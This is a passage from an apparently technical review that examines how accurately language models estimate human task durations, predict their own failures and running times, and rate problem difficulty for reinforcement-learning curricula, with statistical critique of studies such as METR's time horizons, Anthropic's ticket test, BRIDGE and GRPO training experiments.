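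However, the time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR, a research organisation, describes AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and finds most of those lengths by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have little or no background on the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* reports that when METR gave contractors some issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who usually maintain it.

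*FrontierFinance* (2026) had analysts build financial models and found that more complex models didn't always take longer. The paper attributes this partly to practice on similar work and partly to extras such as slides.

Long work can also be easy. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share them out. *WeirdML time horizons*, a blog post about a set of unusual machine-learning problems, describes two tasks that might each take a person days, one because it needs a lot of routine code and the other because it needs a brilliant idea. The author expects AI to have a huge advantage on the first. METR's results also suggest that tasks of similar length can differ in difficulty for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

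Even when similar people do the same task, their times vary a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. That "true length" is an average, and it depends on which kind of average is used. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5. METR uses the geometric mean and estimates that the ordinary mean would make its times about 25% longer (METR, 2026). METR also leaves out failed attempts, and counting them would make the tasks look longer still.

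Neither a model's estimates nor a developer's can closely match individual completion times. According to *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), 33% of human estimates for tasks of a few hours are accurate, 66% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four.

### A thousand software tickets

Anthropic's test of its time estimates used tickets from JIRA, a program in which software teams list the work they need to do. The tickets came from open-source projects and recorded both the developers' own estimates and the hours they eventually tracked. Anthropic compared both kinds of estimate with the tracked hours on 1,000 tasks:

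| Source of the estimates | Rank correlation (rho) | Log-scale correlation (r_log) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes the model's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers', which is fair for the rank correlations, but the gap in r_log is large. The developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in log times (r_log squared), and the model's account for 21%.

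Anthropic doesn't explain why the developers did so much better on r_log than on the rank correlation. The developers probably recognised the very short and very long tickets, which strongly influence r_log, but couldn't order the many tickets of middling length. Developers also like round numbers, and *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* lists 1, 2, 4 and 7 hours as established favourites. Giving tickets the same estimate creates ties, which tend to lower a rank correlation.

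The developers also had more information than Claude. They knew the codebase, understood the background to the request and had seen how long similar tasks took, while Claude saw only the ticket's title and description. A ticket that asks for a fix to a login timeout might need one changed setting or a week of redesign, and it's often impossible to tell which without reading the code. The results therefore don't show whether Claude would do worse than a developer who had the same information.

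Developers may have had another advantage, because their estimates can influence the recorded times. Someone who has promised four hours might stop polishing after four hours, or log four hours after working three and a half. Nobody measured how often this happened here, but it would raise the developers' correlation without changing the model's.

The ten examples, each a task with its true time, lowered rho by 0.05 and raised r_log by 0.02. With 1,000 tickets, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.025, so the rise in r_log could easily be chance.

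The ticket prompt was also quite different from the one behind Anthropic's productivity figures. It asked only for a number of hours, without an explanation, and didn't specify who would do the work. The prompt for conversations described a competent professional, allowed a few sentences of reasoning and showed the model the finished work. The productivity estimates may well be more accurate than the ticket results suggest, but the ticket test can't confirm that.

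### Why the estimates are compressed

Claude's estimates for the tickets were much more compressed than the developers'. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, a study of whether AI agents can judge and control their own running time, measure compression with the slope β in this equation:

log(estimate) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

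If β is 1, the estimates grow in proportion to the true times, even if every estimate is twice as long as it should be. If β is 0.5, a task that takes 16 times as long as another gets an estimate only four times as long.

The slope β equals r_log times the spread of the log estimates divided by the spread of the log times. With Claude's r_log of 0.46, β can reach 1 only if the log estimates are more than twice as spread out as the log times. A sensible estimator's guesses are less spread out than the true times, because when a ticket gives little information about how long the work will take, the safest guess is close to the average. The guesses with the smallest squared error on the log scale have a slope of r_log squared, which is 0.21 for Claude and 0.45 for the developers. At those slopes, a task that takes 16 times as long would get an estimate 1.8 times as long from Claude and 3.5 times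 as long from a developer.

Anthropic didn't publish the slopes, so these numbers only show what to expect from estimators who make the best of limited information. They suggest that much of the compression comes from information missing from the ticket. With this kind of compression, the estimator puts short tasks too high, but the tasks it puts at two hours do typically take two hours. The estimates are misleading when someone uses them to describe how much tasks differ, and Anthropic accepts that the real differences may be larger than the ones it reports.

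People compress durations as well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention Vierordt's law, a finding from 1868 that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones.

The amount of compression varied greatly in their own experiments, where models predicted how long they would take themselves, not how long people would take. In an early study of rebuilding computer programs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks and had slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. In the main study, with 222 tasks, the slope was 0.89 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may be better at this, but the main study also had a wider range of tasks, from short exam questions to projects that take many hours, which probably raises slopes just as it raises correlations.

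### How much of the error is noise?

Could inconsistent answers explain why Claude's r_log was only 0.46?

Random noise in a set of ratings lowers their correlation with everything else. If the noise has nothing to do with the true times, it doesn't change the covariance between ratings and times, but it does widen the spread of the ratings. A correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, so it falls. When a rating's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't noise, the correlation falls by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability. Noise in the times has the same effect, which gives the attenuation formula:

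observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the times)

The "true r" is the correlation the two measurements would have without noise. A reasonable value to try for the reliability of the ratings is 0.89, the lowest agreement between Anthropic's prompt variants. If the tracked times are perfectly reliable, the true r is 0.46 / √(0.89 × 1), or about 0.49, so removing all the noise from wording would raise the correlation by only 0.03. Claude's true r would reach the developers' 0.67 only if the reliability of its ratings were as low as 0.47.

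This calculation is only an illustration, because the reliability of 0.89 comes from conversations and the correlation of 0.46 from software tickets. Claude may have been less consistent on the tickets, because it couldn't reason before answering and the tasks may have been more alike. But even if the reliability were 0.69, as calculated earlier for tasks with half the spread, the true correlation would be only 0.55.

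A reliability of 1 is also too high for the tracked times. Suppose the log times have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two-thirds of the tickets are within a factor of 4.5 of the typical length. If individual developers vary as much as METR's contractors do, a single tracked time has a reliability of about 0.73. Correcting for this and for the ratings' reliability of 0.89 gives a true r of 0.57. But correcting for noisy times would also raise the developers' r of 0.67, so the noise doesn't explain why Claude did worse. The correction also makes sense only for predicting how long a typical person would take. For a manager who wants to know when a particular developer will finish, the variation between developers is part of the error.

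Wording noise therefore explains little of the shortfall. Most of it must come from information missing from the ticket or from mistakes that Claude makes consistently.

### A higher correlation, with estimates as the reference

In February 2026, METR published a check with a much better result. It had collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and wanted to know how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised the agent's side of each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work.

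METR compared 34 of GPT-5's completion-time estimates with estimates from its staff. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, though some were further off.

The 0.83 compares GPT-5's estimates with human estimates, not measured times. Four METR staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issues. Nobody was timed doing the 34 tasks without AI. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 and the staff largely agreed, but not whether either was right. This means the 0.83 isn't directly comparable with Claude's 0.46 on the tickets or the developers' 0.67.

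If GPT-5's errors were unrelated to the staff's errors, the correlation between their estimates would equal the product of their correlations with the true times. No correlation can exceed 1, so a product of 0.83 would require both to be at least 0.83. The staff would then have to be considerably better at estimating times than the developers in Anthropic's data.

That is possible, because they were looking back at finished work while the developers were looking ahead. Alternatively, GPT-5 and the staff may have made some of the same mistakes. For example, both could see the final code and might have overlooked the hours someone would have spent finding the bug before changing three lines.

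Seeing the finished work probably helped GPT-5 a great deal, because a code change shows many details that a ticket leaves open. The 0.83 and the 0.46 are therefore results from two different tasks. The 0.83 is also imprecise. With 34 transcripts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.91, and it should be somewhat wider because the transcripts come from only a few people.

*Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* argues that much of the research on software estimation trains models on developers' estimates and then scores them on how closely they reproduce those estimates, because records of the actual time are much rarer. *Large Language Models for Agile Effort Estimation* is an exception. It compared estimates with the actual effort on finished projects from a small e-commerce business, and found that the company's developers and several of the language models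 were about equally accurate.

### Do models expect people to be too slow?

Several studies found that models' estimates were too long. Claude tended to overestimate how long the tickets would take. GPT-5 gave longer times than METR's staff did for most of the 34 transcripts.

*WeirdML time horizons* reports the largest gap. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long a median AI researcher would need to reach various scores on 17 machine-learning tasks. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author estimated times for three of the tasks before seeing the models' answers. The author's estimates were about a third as long as the models' for the lowest score and about an eighth as long for the highest.

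Nobody timed a person on those tasks either, so the author could be the one who was wrong. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take (the planning fallacy), so when a model's estimate is higher than a person's, the person's error may explain some of the gap. The ticket data are better evidence because they compare Claude's estimates with tracked hours, and those estimates were too long.

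METR suggests several reasons for the gap on its transcripts. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user quit, so it included work that nobody kept. It also processed each session separately and could miss that a later session had undone the work. Finally, it estimated times for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff specialise in their work and do it faster.

The last reason depends partly on the prompt. In the e-commerce study, the large models gave shorter estimates when the prompt described a more experienced or more optimistic developer, and experience had the larger effect. Some models with 4 to 8 billion parameters did not do this consistently.

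Small changes in wording matter much less. In a preliminary test of 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long tasks would take. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the average estimate by about 3%, and replacing "complete" with "finish" changed it by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol. These shifts are far too small to explain estimates that are three times too long.

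Fable's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, which is about two years of full-time work. The models sometimes named the person who had originally done the job, so they may have been partly recalling the project's history rather than estimating how long it would take.

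### Times calculated from models' successes and failures

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used models' successes and failures to estimate how long tasks take people, without asking any model for a time estimate. They fitted an item response model to the results of more than a hundred models and agents on several benchmarks, which gave a difficulty for each task. For METR's tasks, which have human completion times, they then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time. The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26. They could then use the line to convert the difficulty of any other task into hours.

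For comparison, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro read descriptions of the tasks and estimated the times directly. The comparison used two benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, each labeled as taking under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. BRIDGE matched these labels substantially better than either model did. The models' estimates fell within a narrow range and didn't separate the longer categories well. The prompt listed the same four time ranges and described the kind of work in each, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. However, the labels are human estimates, as an early version of METR's main paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), points out. BRIDGE was therefore better at reproducing people's estimates, but nobody knows how long most of the issues would really take.

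Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions, does have measured times. They record how long it took until someone first solved each challenge. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got the order of the challenges roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. BRIDGE had an R² of 0.45, and 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. (Both figures can be right only if most of the challenges took similar times or the few misses were very large.)

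The models overestimated times on Cybench partly because the prompt asked how long an experienced security researcher would take working alone, while the recorded time is that of whoever finished first. If the times of ten equally skilled competitors varied as much as those of METR's contractors, the fastest would typically need only about 30% of the median time, so a perfect answer to the prompt would look more than three times too long. BRIDGE has a similar mismatch, since its scale comes from METR's contractors and not from competition winners, so it may have got the level right partly by luck.

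Performance data don't always produce good time estimates either. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method based only on the share of models that solved each task, and it substantially underestimated the times on both benchmarks. BRIDGE did better because it also takes into account which models succeeded. But many models have to attempt the tasks first, and Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that no model solved because their difficulties would have been unreliable. A direct estimate needs only a task description, so it can be made even for tasks that no model has solved.

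## Do ratings predict which tasks a model fails, and can they order its training data?

Some users of difficulty ratings care about how well a model does on a task, not how well people do. A developer who could predict which tasks a model will fail could give those tasks to a person or a stronger model. A team training a model could pick the tasks the model would learn most from.

In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, models rated the questions they failed as only slightly harder than the ones they solved. But they were rating how hard the questions were for students, and a model may predict its failures better when asked about its own performance.

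### Ratings after the attempt

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with 12 models and 38 tasks, including finding checkmate in one move, translating proverbs and answering hard physics exam questions. Besides the effort and ability ratings described earlier, each model gave ratings after answering for its confidence and four other qualities, such as how pleasant the task was.

They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each rating separates right answers from wrong ones. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a better rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For effort, a lower rating counts as better. Suppose a model reports efforts of 3 and 5 on two questions it gets right, and 5 and 8 on two it gets wrong. Of the four pairs of a right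 and a wrong answer, the right answer has the lower effort in three and the same effort in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

Some of the real figures were about that high. On a representative selection of the tasks, ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89 for both GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Effort ratings had AUROCs of 0.89 for a Qwen model and 0.83 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Researchers usually ask models to rate their confidence, but for most models another rating was a better predictor. The best of the seven ratings beat confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. That gap is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the seven, so the best could not do worse. But the best rating was nearly always one related to competence, usually effort or ability, which wouldn't happen if the differences were only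 chance. For GPT-5.2 mini, the gap also closed when the model had to give four possible answers with a confidence for each, which raised the AUROC to 0.89.

Like a rank correlation, the AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't show whether they are too optimistic overall. Almost all the models' confidence ratings were too optimistic. Effort ratings, converted to the same scale, were closer to the true accuracy on average.

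Effort worked best on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mostly need recall. This makes sense, since extra effort doesn't help a model produce a fact it never learned.

The main doubt about these results is that the tasks were mixed. A model could get a high AUROC by giving low ability ratings to every chess problem and high ones to every reading question, without separating the chess problems it solves from the ones it fails. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the ratings mostly kept their predictive value after they controlled for an outside difficulty rating, and that larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks. Both findings suggest that the ratings reflect something about the particular model. Still, someone with a thousand similar questions should expect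 an AUROC below 0.89, for the same reason that correlations fall when items are similar in difficulty.

### Ratings before the attempt

A rating given after a model attempts a task can help users decide whether to trust its answer, but choosing which tasks to give the model requires a prediction made before the attempt.

In a separate experiment on the hard tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline questions. In some versions the model first had to consider how much effort the question would take, or its effort, ability and confidence together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the questions each model chose to answer:

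| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered effort first | Considered all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Declining questions at random would leave these percentages unchanged, so Claude and DeepSeek had some ability to predict their failures. That ability was limited, since Claude was still wrong on almost six in ten of the questions it chose to answer.

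Gemini's figures barely changed because it declined almost none of the questions it would get wrong. Its ratings before the task were more informative than this behaviour suggests, so a developer might get better results by collecting the ratings and applying a cut-off than by letting the model decide whether to answer.

The paper also scores the decisions with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of its failures that it declined. Claude's best F1 was 0.59. Declining every question would have scored 0.84, because Claude fails most of them, so the percentages in the table are a better guide.

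### Estimates of running time

A model can also estimate how long a task will take it. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models for such estimates on 68 tasks and then timed the models. The tasks ranged from a one-line program to a program for matching text patterns, and took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
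| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two larger models gave estimates that would suit a person, often tens of seconds or minutes for tasks the models finished in a few seconds. This is probably because their training text contains many examples of how long tasks take people, while nothing in a prompt shows a model how fast it is running, which depends on the hardware and how busy the server is.

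Dividing GPT-5's estimates by six would correct a uniform sixfold overestimate, but it would not improve their 0.55 correlation with the true times, which is the bigger problem. The two small models had better medians, but their estimates had no significant relation to the true times. OLMo's estimates also spanned too narrow a range, at 1.15 times the true duration for trivial tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones.

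Garikaparthi then asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. On randomly chosen pairs they were almost always right, but in many of those pairs one task took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 pairs chosen to be misleading, accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%. In 11 of these, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right. Garikaparthi takes this as evidence that GPT-5 judges time by apparent complexity. That is plausible, but if four models had guessed at random on 11 pairs, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one got two or fewer right.

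Models' time estimates weren't much better after they had finished the task, either. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that had taken 8. In six longer tasks, where the models used tools to build or repair software, the estimates they made beforehand were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old. In AgentTime, which covered a much wider range of tasks, newer models' estimates rose almost in proportion to the true running times.

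### Why training needs tasks that a model sometimes solves

A curriculum sets which tasks a model is trained on and in what order, traditionally from easy to hard. Curricula matter most in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models' reasoning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning behind right answers more likely.

In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts each problem several times, often eight. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then encourages or discourages each attempt according to its advantage:

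advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the rewards on the problems where it most needs to improve. The same happens when all eight are right, but it matters less in that case.

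How often this happens depends on the model's pass rate p. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The variance of the rewards, p(1 − p), is a common measure of how much a problem can teach, and it peaks at p = 0.5:

| Pass rate p | p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
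|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 34% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 34% |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the decline less steep than p(1 − p) suggests, because it enlarges the advantages in groups with few right answers. In large groups, the average size of an advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which also peaks at a pass rate of 50% but is still 44% of its peak at 5%.

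Training results are consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question before training. Accuracy rose by about 37 percentage points on training questions that the model had solved 65 to 128 times, and by about 25 points on those it had solved 17 to 64 times. It barely improved on questions the model had almost never solved. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full set.

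A team can still use the hardest problems instead of discarding them. Cai and colleagues trained models on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems per round, all near the limit of what the model being trained could solve, and then used GRPO. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In *CLPO* (2025), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had the model rewrite hard problems as simpler ones with the same answer. Both methods still need a way to find the hard problems.

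### Difficulty belongs to one model at one time

Problems that are hard for one language model can be easy for another. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, on 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano didn't always solve. Almost a third (32.3%) moved between never, sometimes and always solved. Some of this is chance, because the second model had only eight attempts per problem. A problem with a 5% pass rate would switch between "never" and "sometimes" in 45% of repeat tests with the same model.

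The number of problems that count as hard also depends on the test conditions. When *MagicBeanStalk* raised the limit on the length of gpt-oss-120b's answers from about 16,000 tokens to 64,000, the share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. The model and the problems were the same, but the model had room to finish its answers.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. At each of 14 points during training, the model attempted 1,495 of the problems 32 times each. Its average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%.

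At the start, 270 problems had medium difficulty (pass rates between 37.5% and 62.5%). Only 56 of them (21%) were still in that range at the end. Chance explains some of this movement, but not most of it. If pass rates are spread evenly around this range, retesting an unchanged model with 32 attempts would keep roughly two-thirds of the problems in it.

The order of the problems changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements. A fixed difficulty rating could therefore remain useful for ordering problems even after it can no longer pick out the ones with a 50% pass rate.

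Li, Chen and Lu also report that problems often become easier and then harder again. They counted at least one such reversal in 53% of problems, ignoring changes of less than 12.5 percentage points. But 12.5 points is the standard error of the difference between two measurements of a medium-difficulty problem, so many of these reversals are probably noise. When they ignored changes of less than 25 points, only 5% of problems had a reversal.

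### Ways to judge difficulty for training

Ratings from another model cost little, and a developer has to collect them only once. But in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o labelled 83% of hard programming problems as easy. Those labels are wrong about the level of difficulty, and they also don't separate most of the hard problems from easy ones, so they can't put them in order. When GPT-4o wrote its own "hard" problems and then rated them, it called almost all of them medium. It therefore rated its own problems harder than most of the real hard ones, so a developer who mixes the two could put them in the wrong order.

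Labels from people, such as a school grade or a competition level, are often already available and can match a model's results fairly well. MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, has difficulty levels from 1 to 5. In *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model given ordinary training solved 88%, 80%, 77%, 66% and 46% of the problems at levels 1 to 5 respectively. The order is right, but the levels are coarse. Level 5 must contain many problems that the model nearly always solves and many that it never solves, and the label can't separate them.

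Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, argue that difficulty based on people's results is a more stable signal than difficulty based on models' results. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a problem's difficulty from the numbers inside a model as it processes the text, rather than asking models for ratings. The best rank correlation was 0.88 for competition maths, where difficulty came from people's results, and 0.58 for GSM8K, where it came from other models' results. During reinforcement learning, the probes for difficulty based on people's results became more accurate, while those for difficulty based on models' results became less accurate.

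This suggests that models contain more information about difficulty than their stated ratings show, but it is weaker evidence about which signal to train on. The two figures come from different sets of problems. Competition problems may vary more in difficulty than school word problems, and a wider range of difficulty raises a correlation. The GSM8K values also came from a fixed collection of other models, so the decline during training isn't evidence against measuring the pass rate of the model being trained.

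*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (Jung and Jung, 2025) proposes measuring a problem's difficulty by counting the steps in a strong model's written solution. A person can check the count, and it doesn't change as the trained model improves. The paper offers hypotheses but no training results. One weakness is that steps differ in difficulty, so a problem with fewer steps can be harder. A model that gets each of 20 routine steps right 99% of the time solves the whole problem 82% of the time. If a two-step problem depends on an idea the model finds in one attempt out of five, the model solves it at most 20% of the time.

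A measured pass rate avoids these problems because it is the quantity that GRPO depends on, but measuring it takes much more compute. Zhou and colleagues' training set had 35,512 problems, so eight attempts at each would take about 284,000 attempts, and the pass rates would start to go out of date once training resumed. GRPO produces pass rates without extra compute for the problems it trains on, but only after the model has made the attempts, which is too late to avoid wasting them.

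### Training on ratings and on pass rates

Zhou and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with GRPO several times, changing only how they estimated difficulty. Every method except random selection favoured problems with an estimated failure rate near 50%.

In one version, the model being trained rated the problems itself. Another used the failure rate from the last time the model had attempted a problem. A third, Zhou and colleagues' own method, kept a store of past attempts and gave more weight to those that the current model would be likely to produce. The table gives the accuracy on MATH-500 after training:

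| Source of the difficulty estimates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 67.4% |
| Failure rate at the last attempt | 67.9% |
| The model's own ratings | 69.8% |
| Reweighted past attempts | 69.8% |

Three other methods got between 69.0% and 69.7%: one based on similar problems, one on the model's uncertainty about its next words, and one on a running statistical estimate of the pass rate.

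The ratings did as well as the best method based on pass rates. With 500 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the test can't rank the methods reliably. On four other maths benchmarks, the version with ratings beat the version with the last failure rate on two, lost on one and tied on one.

The ratings were inaccurate, though, differing from the model's current failure rate by more than 0.25 on average, or two attempts out of eight. Two separate measurements with eight attempts each differ by about 0.17 on average, so no method's measured error could be much lower than that. The ratings also overestimated the difficulty of easy problems. For all the existing methods, errors began to grow after about 40 training steps.

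These poor estimates may have worked so well because the exact pass rate matters little over a wide range. A problem with a pass rate anywhere from 20% to 80% gives a mixed group at least 83% of the time, so the ratings only have to exclude problems that are far too easy or far too hard. Better estimates did seem to speed up training. Two of the methods that had them reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than the ratings did, although they finished at about the same level.

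It is unclear how far this result generalises. The model was tiny by current standards and rated problems for itself, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with ratings from a large outside model. No version remeasured every problem's pass rate at each step to select problems, because that would have taken too much compute.

### How noisy pass rates are

A pass rate measured from a few attempts is uncertain. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 5% and it gets eight attempts, it fails all of them about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The other 34% of the time, it solves the problem at least once, so the measured pass rate is 12.5% or more. If a developer calls a problem hard when its measured pass rate is 10% or less, two measurements of this problem give it the same label only 55% of the time. A problem with a true pass rate of 15% also gets the "hard" label 27% of the time.

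Some training methods use even fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues normally used four and labeled a problem medium only if exactly two were right. A problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving on each attempt would get this label only 37.5% of the time.

Chakma and colleagues measured the effect across 1,023 maths problems, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They counted a problem as hard if its pass rate was 10% or less. To compare two measurements, they used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of problems that were hard in both divided by the number that were hard in at least one. It is 1 when the two sets of hard problems are identical.

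| Attempts per problem | Expected agreement between two measurements |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

These figures come from a statistical model of the pass rates. Before collecting new data, Chakma and colleagues recorded its predictions of 0.81 for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, so its predictions may be slightly low. The figure for 242 attempts lies beyond the data they fitted, and the numbers would differ for another model or cut-off.

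Agreement improves slowly because the remaining disagreements are about problems close to the cut-off. Ordering problems well takes far fewer attempts. If true pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the result of a single attempt correlates at 0.58 with the true pass rate, and the average of eight attempts correlates at 0.89. A difficulty rating would need a correlation above 0.58 to be more informative than letting the model try once. However, an attempt may take thousands of tokens, while a rating can take one or two.

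Ratings could in principle be more useful among very hard problems. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5% fails all eight attempts 96% of the time, so eight attempts can't reliably separate it from one with a pass rate of 5%. None of these experiments tested whether ratings can.

Noise can also mislead researchers. Chakma and colleagues re-examined a claim that some problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model occasionally solves them but doesn't improve on them during training. In their data the model did improve on these problems, at a little over a third of the rate for "learnable" ones. Which problems counted as unlearnable depended heavily on how they combined the results of five training runs. The published rule classed 74 problems as unlearnable, another reasonable rule classed 228, and each run on its own gave about 148.

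This is partly because the published rule excluded any problem that had never earned a reward in one of the runs, on the assumption that the model couldn't solve it. With 128 more attempts, the model solved 116 of the 218 excluded problems at least once. Pooling attempts works better than splitting them. One measurement with 128 attempts gave an agreement of 0.88. Four measurements of 32 attempts gave 0.79 when a problem counted as hard only if all four agreed.

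None of this proves that noisy labels harm training. Chakma and colleagues removed two sets of "unlearnable" problems, one containing 5% of the usable training signal and the other 28%, and the resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size, but it fits the DARE result, where inaccurate ratings also did little damage.

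### Should training move on to harder problems?

If problems with a 50% pass rate give the strongest signal, the obvious plan is to keep choosing problems at that rate as the model improves. Li, Chen and Lu compared this plan with several others, running each three times. In the staged version, training moved through five overlapping ranges of difficulty, starting with problems that the model currently solved in five to seven of eight attempts and ending with those it solved in one to three. Training moved to the next range when the model stopped improving on a separate set of problems.

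| Training plan | Average accuracy on the GSM8K test |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.44% |
| Always medium (3 to 5 right out of 8) | 64.49% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.22% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard (2 to 4 right) | 65.91% |
| Staged, then 100 more updates on harder problems (1 to 3 right) | 64.05% |

Always choosing medium problems worked no better than choosing problems without regard to difficulty. Moving on to slightly harder problems helped in all three runs, but then moving to still harder ones made the model worse in all three. A lack of mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, can't easily explain that drop, because a problem with one to three right answers out of eight always has a mixed group. The signal on a single problem therefore doesn't determine how much a model learns over a whole course of training.

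The staged plan beat the fixed order by only three, five and 19 problems out of 1,319 in the three runs. But the comparison favoured the first three plans, because Li, Chen and Lu picked the best test result from each run of those plans, while they used separate problems to decide when to stop the staged one.

The fixed order is the plan closest to using a difficulty rating, because it relied on one set of estimates made before training. By the later stages, those estimates were well out of date. At one point, the next 500 problems had an expected pass rate of 40% and an actual rate of 56%. The fixed order still achieved about half of the staged plan's gain over no selection. However, its estimates came from 32 attempts at every problem, which gives a far more accurate order than any of the difficulty ratings described so far.

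## What errors enter an evaluation calibrated with model ratings?

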